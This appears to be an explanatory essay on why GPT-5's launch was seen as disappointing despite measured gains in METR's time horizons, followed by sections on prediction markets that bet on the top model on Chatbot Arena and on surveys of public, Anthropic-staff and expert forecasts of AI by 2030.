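*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of about two hours, rather than being near 50% on each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

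Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, o3's horizon of 92 minutes would have grown to about 133 minutes in the 16 weeks between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes.

Such a close match is partly luck, because the estimates are imprecise. METR estimates 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model in the series, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A range of the same relative width for GPT-5 would run from about one hour to five, which includes o3's score. GPT-5's lead over o3 is probably more certain than those ranges imply, because both models attempted the same kinds of tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores.

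GPT-5 also did far better than GPT-4o at repairing software. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o scored 30.8 percent. CAISI, the US government's testing body, gave GPT-5 a lower score of 63.0 percent, which is still twice GPT-4o's.

### Why users saw so little of the improvement

Most of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 was on tasks that few people give a chatbot. METR's curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

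chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks 25 minutes long, and o3 on tasks 20 minutes long. Combined with the 50 percent horizons, these figures give a *β* of about 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for o3. The following estimates use those values.

| Time the task takes a person | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 89% |
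| 2 hours | 44% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 26% |

A person who asked both models questions that take one or ten minutes to answer would have noticed almost no difference. The percentages are approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes, so the advantage on long tasks doesn't depend on the 2-to-30-minute range, where METR's curve fits worst.

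Frequent releases also divided the progress since GPT-4 into small steps. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's later time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and a revised 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 45 times GPT-4's, but only one and a half times o3's on METR's original measurements. Enthusiasts had used o3 for months and compared GPT-5 with it.

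Most other users had never made a habit of using a reasoning model. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that with GPT-5, the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Because these are daily figures, someone who used o3 once a week would count on only one day in seven, so more people had probably tried a reasoning model than the figures suggest. Fast Company (2025) nevertheless reported the figure of under 1 percent as the share of free users who had ever queried one before the launch.

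After the launch, about 93 percent of free users still didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, so they were mostly comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5's chat model, while the best test scores came from the reasoning model. They had also missed much of the earlier progress, because o1 had required a subscription.

People who had never used o3 therefore had the most to gain from GPT-5, but they were also the least likely to choose its reasoning mode themselves. They depended on a router to choose it for them, and the router failed on the first day.

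### From a bad launch to a claim about AI as a whole

Commentators soon treated GPT-5's reception as evidence about the whole field. A section of ITPro's article headed "AI plateau?" contrasts OpenAI's talk of AGI with a researcher's more skeptical view. An article in Transformer expressed concern that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and that preparing for much more powerful AI would seem less urgent.

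Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post. Sacks argued that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking one another, whereas people who feared a catastrophe had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. He concluded that power would stay spread among competing companies, and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

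Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies and warned that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme predictions. So the political argument didn't depend on thinking GPT-5 was a bad model.

Models can stay close together at any speed, which weakens Sacks's argument. If five companies all double their models' time horizons every four months, they will keep overtaking one another while AI advances very quickly. Similar scores are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, but they don't show how fast the companies were advancing or whether AI had begun to speed up research. Transformer made the second half of this point at the time, citing GPT-5's place on METR's trend, and feared that people like Sacks would have "a false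 sense of security".

It is harder to show that the launch changed any policy. The disappointment gave the administration a convenient argument for a position it already held. President Trump had previously called for federal rules that would override state rules. Sacks's post proposed no specific rule, although it warned that governments and companies might together turn AI safety work into censorship. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks equated calls for more safety measures with giving up the AI race.

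### The skeptics' best evidence

In August 2025, there was better evidence than screenshots for doubting the pace of progress. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, behind Grok 4's 16 percent. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5's time horizon had risen by only five minutes. A reader replying to tdo saw this as strong evidence against AI 2027, a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply and the 80 percent horizon reaches about four hours by the end of 2025. Another reader pointed out that GPT-5 scored about 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 85 percent that the scenario expected that month.

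There was also reason to doubt that high scores led to useful work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it was making them faster. In a small follow-up, an AI agent's code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

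This evidence was good reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts and to avoid treating benchmark scores as a measure of practical value. It didn't show that capability had stopped improving. According to the same METR report, the latest models may have been advancing faster than the long-term trend, and the programmers in the trial had used tools that predated GPT-5.

### What happened by late 2026

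Progress on programming tasks sped up. According to Understanding AI, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. This was four times GPT-5's revised figure, which means the horizon had doubled about every three months. In the same month, METR (2026) reported new data on programmers' productivity, this time suggesting that newer tools made them faster. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

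In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which includes GPT-5's launch. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

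The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. But if any of these estimates is right, the field had not stalled in August 2025.

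Sacks was right that competition would continue. In November 2026, models from several companies were still close together at the top of the rankings. His dismissal of self-improving AI looks much weaker now that AI appears to be speeding up the work of at least one of those companies.

Even people who pay for the best public model may now underestimate progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Many users could have corrected their impression of GPT-5 in 2025 by selecting "Thinking", but nobody outside the companies can try the unreleased models.

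The skeptics' doubts about practical value have held up better than the claim of a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

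*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how AI performs in their daily work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard the organization expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

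## Bets and forecasts built on lay judgments

After GPT-5's launch, commentators turned their impressions of one model into predictions about the whole field. Other people bet on which model is best. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a chosen company or model ranks first at the end of the month, and nothing otherwise. A price of 97 cents means traders see roughly a 97 percent chance. Both markets use Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard to determine the winner, so traders are predicting how visitors to that site will vote.

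### How the markets choose a winner

Polymarket users bet on which company has the best AI model, while Kalshi users bet on which model is on top. The rules below are for December 2026 and come from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). DeFi Rate also promotes betting offers, but its trading figures come from the two markets' own data.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
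|---|---|---|
| What the trader picks | A company | A named model |
| Time of check (US Eastern) | Noon | 10 a.m. |
| Style control | Off | Off |
| If ranks are tied | Higher score, then alphabetical order | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Trading volume, August–December 2025 | $58.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Trading volume, January–October 2026 | $142.9 million | $9.9 million |

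These sums cover only the monthly markets. They also overstate the money at risk, because a contract that changes hands five times counts five times, and every contract in Kalshi's total counts as $1 even if the buyer paid 3 cents.

Small differences in the rules can change who gets paid. According to the copy of the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, Polymarket's October 2025 market broke ties by alphabetical order alone, so a tie between Google and xAI would have paid out on Google. That market left style control off, but the Polymarket contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* left it on. Two markets with nearly the same title could therefore resolve to different companies on the same day.

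Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the formal terms of the bet, starts from a column called "Rank (UB)", which is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the margins of error. Models that are too close to separate can therefore share first place. The model with the highest score is always among them, because no other model can be clearly above it, and it wins the first tie-break. Only bets on that model pay out, even if its lead is a single point.

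Betting on a named model also carries the risk that an unlisted model will come first, as happened on Kalshi in July, September and October 2026. Anthropic won Polymarket's July market, so someone who correctly expected an Anthropic model to lead that month could have bought a Claude contract on Kalshi and lost the whole stake.

### What a price of 97 cents means

In August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched, Polymarket's best-model market resolved to Google and Kalshi's resolved to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. A trader who had bought 100 OpenAI contracts at 30 cents each would have lost the whole $30 whether OpenAI's best model had finished a hundred points behind or only one point behind, which is practically a tie.

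Of Polymarket's 15 monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic won eight, Google won seven, and OpenAI won none. Other measures often put OpenAI at or near the top. In October 2026, when Google won again, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Someone who followed only the Polymarket results might conclude that OpenAI had fallen behind for more than a year.

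The price also doesn't show how large a lead is. On November 24, 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25 percent chance of winning that month and Anthropic 1.45 percent. Two days earlier, Google's best model had been 20 points ahead of Anthropic's on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, enough to win about 53 percent of votes between the two. The gap in the scores the market used may have been somewhat different, because the leaderboard's default scores include style control.

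A small lead can justify a high price if it is unlikely to disappear before the market closes. Suppose the gap between two models changes by about 10 points (one standard deviation) in the time remaining. A 20-point lead would then survive about 98 percent of the time. More votes or less time remaining would make traders more confident without making either model more capable. A new model could change these odds, so traders also have to guess when companies will release one.

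A reader who sees a headline about a 97 percent favorite to have "the best AI model" could easily take the figure as a forecast of capability, or even as a sign that the favorite is far ahead. DeFi Rate explains that the winner is not necessarily the best model for every task, but only near the end of a page headlined "Google leads the race for November's best AI model".

### Why traders need a simple rule

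There is a good case for settling bets this way, since the leaderboard changes often and anyone can look it up. A market with a vague rule may have no clear winner. In February 2026, Kalshi couldn't decide whether Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show, because she danced but it was unclear whether she sang. Kalshi settled the contracts at their last prices, 74 cents for "no" and 26 cents for "yes" (Fortune, 2026). Traders had wagered more than $47 million on that market. Traders would probably argue even more about "the best AI model" without a leaderboard to settle the question.

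Blind votes contain information about capability, so a company that keeps winning these markets probably has strong models. A benchmark would measure capability more directly, but companies can tune their models to it, and its scores can saturate. The simplest improvement would be to change the market's title to "Which company will lead Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard?", which has the same checkable answer and is much harder to misunderstand.

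Because money is at stake, a trader could also plant votes to change the result. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, a page about a related Kalshi market, lists a ban on trading by the leaderboard's employees and by anyone with important nonpublic information. The ban presumably covers a developer's staff who know a release date, but it doesn't obviously cover a trader who votes on the site.

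That market's target is also less meaningful than it looks, because only the gaps between Arena scores matter.

### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Most people never bet on AI, but they form expectations about it, which can affect their choice of career or their views on regulation. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people who expect little from AI in the future are not underestimating what it can do today. The study compared the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which either employed the researchers or published the study.

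Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between August 11 and 23, 2026, and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff the same month and received 1,334 responses. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, both groups were asked about eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They predicted when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that task.

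The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
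| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

Differences in how the surveys were run may explain some of the 52-percentage-point gap, but they couldn't plausibly explain all of it. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. If the question about discoveries fell within that range, about 31 to 34 percent of everyone asked said yes. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public sample came from people who had signed up for online surveys, so it excluded adults who don't use the internet.

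The public's view may also be changing quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 percent. The increase is probably too large to be sampling error alone.

### Why people can agree about today and disagree about 2030

A forecast depends on how fast someone thinks AI is improving as well as on how good they think it is now. Suppose two people agree that AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, but one thinks this length doubles every eight months and the other thinks it doubles every four. The first expects AI to handle 64-hour tasks in four years, and the second expects 4,096-hour tasks, or about two years of full-time work. If AI can actually complete two-hour tasks today, correcting the first person's estimate would raise their forecast only to 128 hours.

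Misjudging how capable a model is may matter less for long-term forecasts than misjudging how much it improved on the last one. Most users are poorly placed to judge that improvement, as with GPT-5.

Anthropic's staff see far more of the change. By August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Staff outside technical roles used AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Someone who has watched that increase over nine months has a reason to expect rapid progress.

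But many of the staff probably joined an AI company because they already expected AI to transform the world. They benefit if it succeeds, and they may assume that other workplaces will change as quickly as their own. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that they are right.

Although the public and staff largely agreed about present AI, both groups could be wrong about the same tasks. Eight broad questions also can't show whether people know where a model will fail, and Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did not know. The two groups did disagree about how much time AI saves now. When the researchers used each person's answers to calculate economic growth in 2030, the median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. Experience with AI at work may therefore still shape forecasts, even if views of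 what AI can do in principle do not.

### How outside experts compare

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

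These dates show that some people who follow AI closely expect much slower change than the Anthropic staff's answers might suggest. The dates don't directly contradict the staff's expectations, because an AI model could make one great discovery long before it could do every office job.

The survey also asked about METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The last column below is calculated from each group's two forecasts, using the middle of the forecast year as the date.

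| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Nearly 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 7 years |

All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in the eight months to the end of 2026. The public's forecasts imply that the next doubling after that would take about seven years, though these are medians from two separate questions, so no one person necessarily held both views. The public's forecasts were close to the experts' for the near future but far lower for the longer term, much as in Anthropic's survey.

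All or nearly all of the short-term forecasts were too cautious. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

The public also raised its estimate of AI's impact the least. In the summer of 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Perhaps the public saw less of the progress during those nine months, or gave it less weight.

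### Whether better information would change forecasts or policy views

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to see different information before they make their forecasts. One group could see how today's models score on controlled tests, another could see how scores have changed over two years, and a third could see neither. If beliefs about the speed of progress matter most, the second group's forecasts should change more than the first's. Anthropic and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't assign information this way in their surveys, so the results can't show what caused people's expectations.

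Information can change people's opinions of a current model. Morabito and colleagues showed people misleading test scores for a chatbot, and the scores changed how intelligent participants thought it was before they used it. But the researchers didn't ask them about AI in 2030 or about policy. Anthropic plans to repeat a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans to see how attitudes change as models improve. Repeated surveys can track a trend, but other things besides the models change between them, including the news and the economy.

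Even if better information raised people's forecasts, their policy views might not change in an obvious direction. The public expected slower progress than experts did, but was also less likely to think AI would be good for the US over the next 20 years (42 percent, compared with 57.5 percent of experts). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which US voters and AI experts both favored regulation, but voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely than experts did. People can evidently want AI regulated without expecting it to advance very fast.

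Forecasts do seem to affect what people expect for jobs. In both of Anthropic's samples, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the relationship was very similar in the two groups. If the public came to share the staff's view of what AI will be able to do, many people might therefore worry more about unemployment. That prediction assumes that changing one belief would change the other, which a survey taken at one time can't establish.
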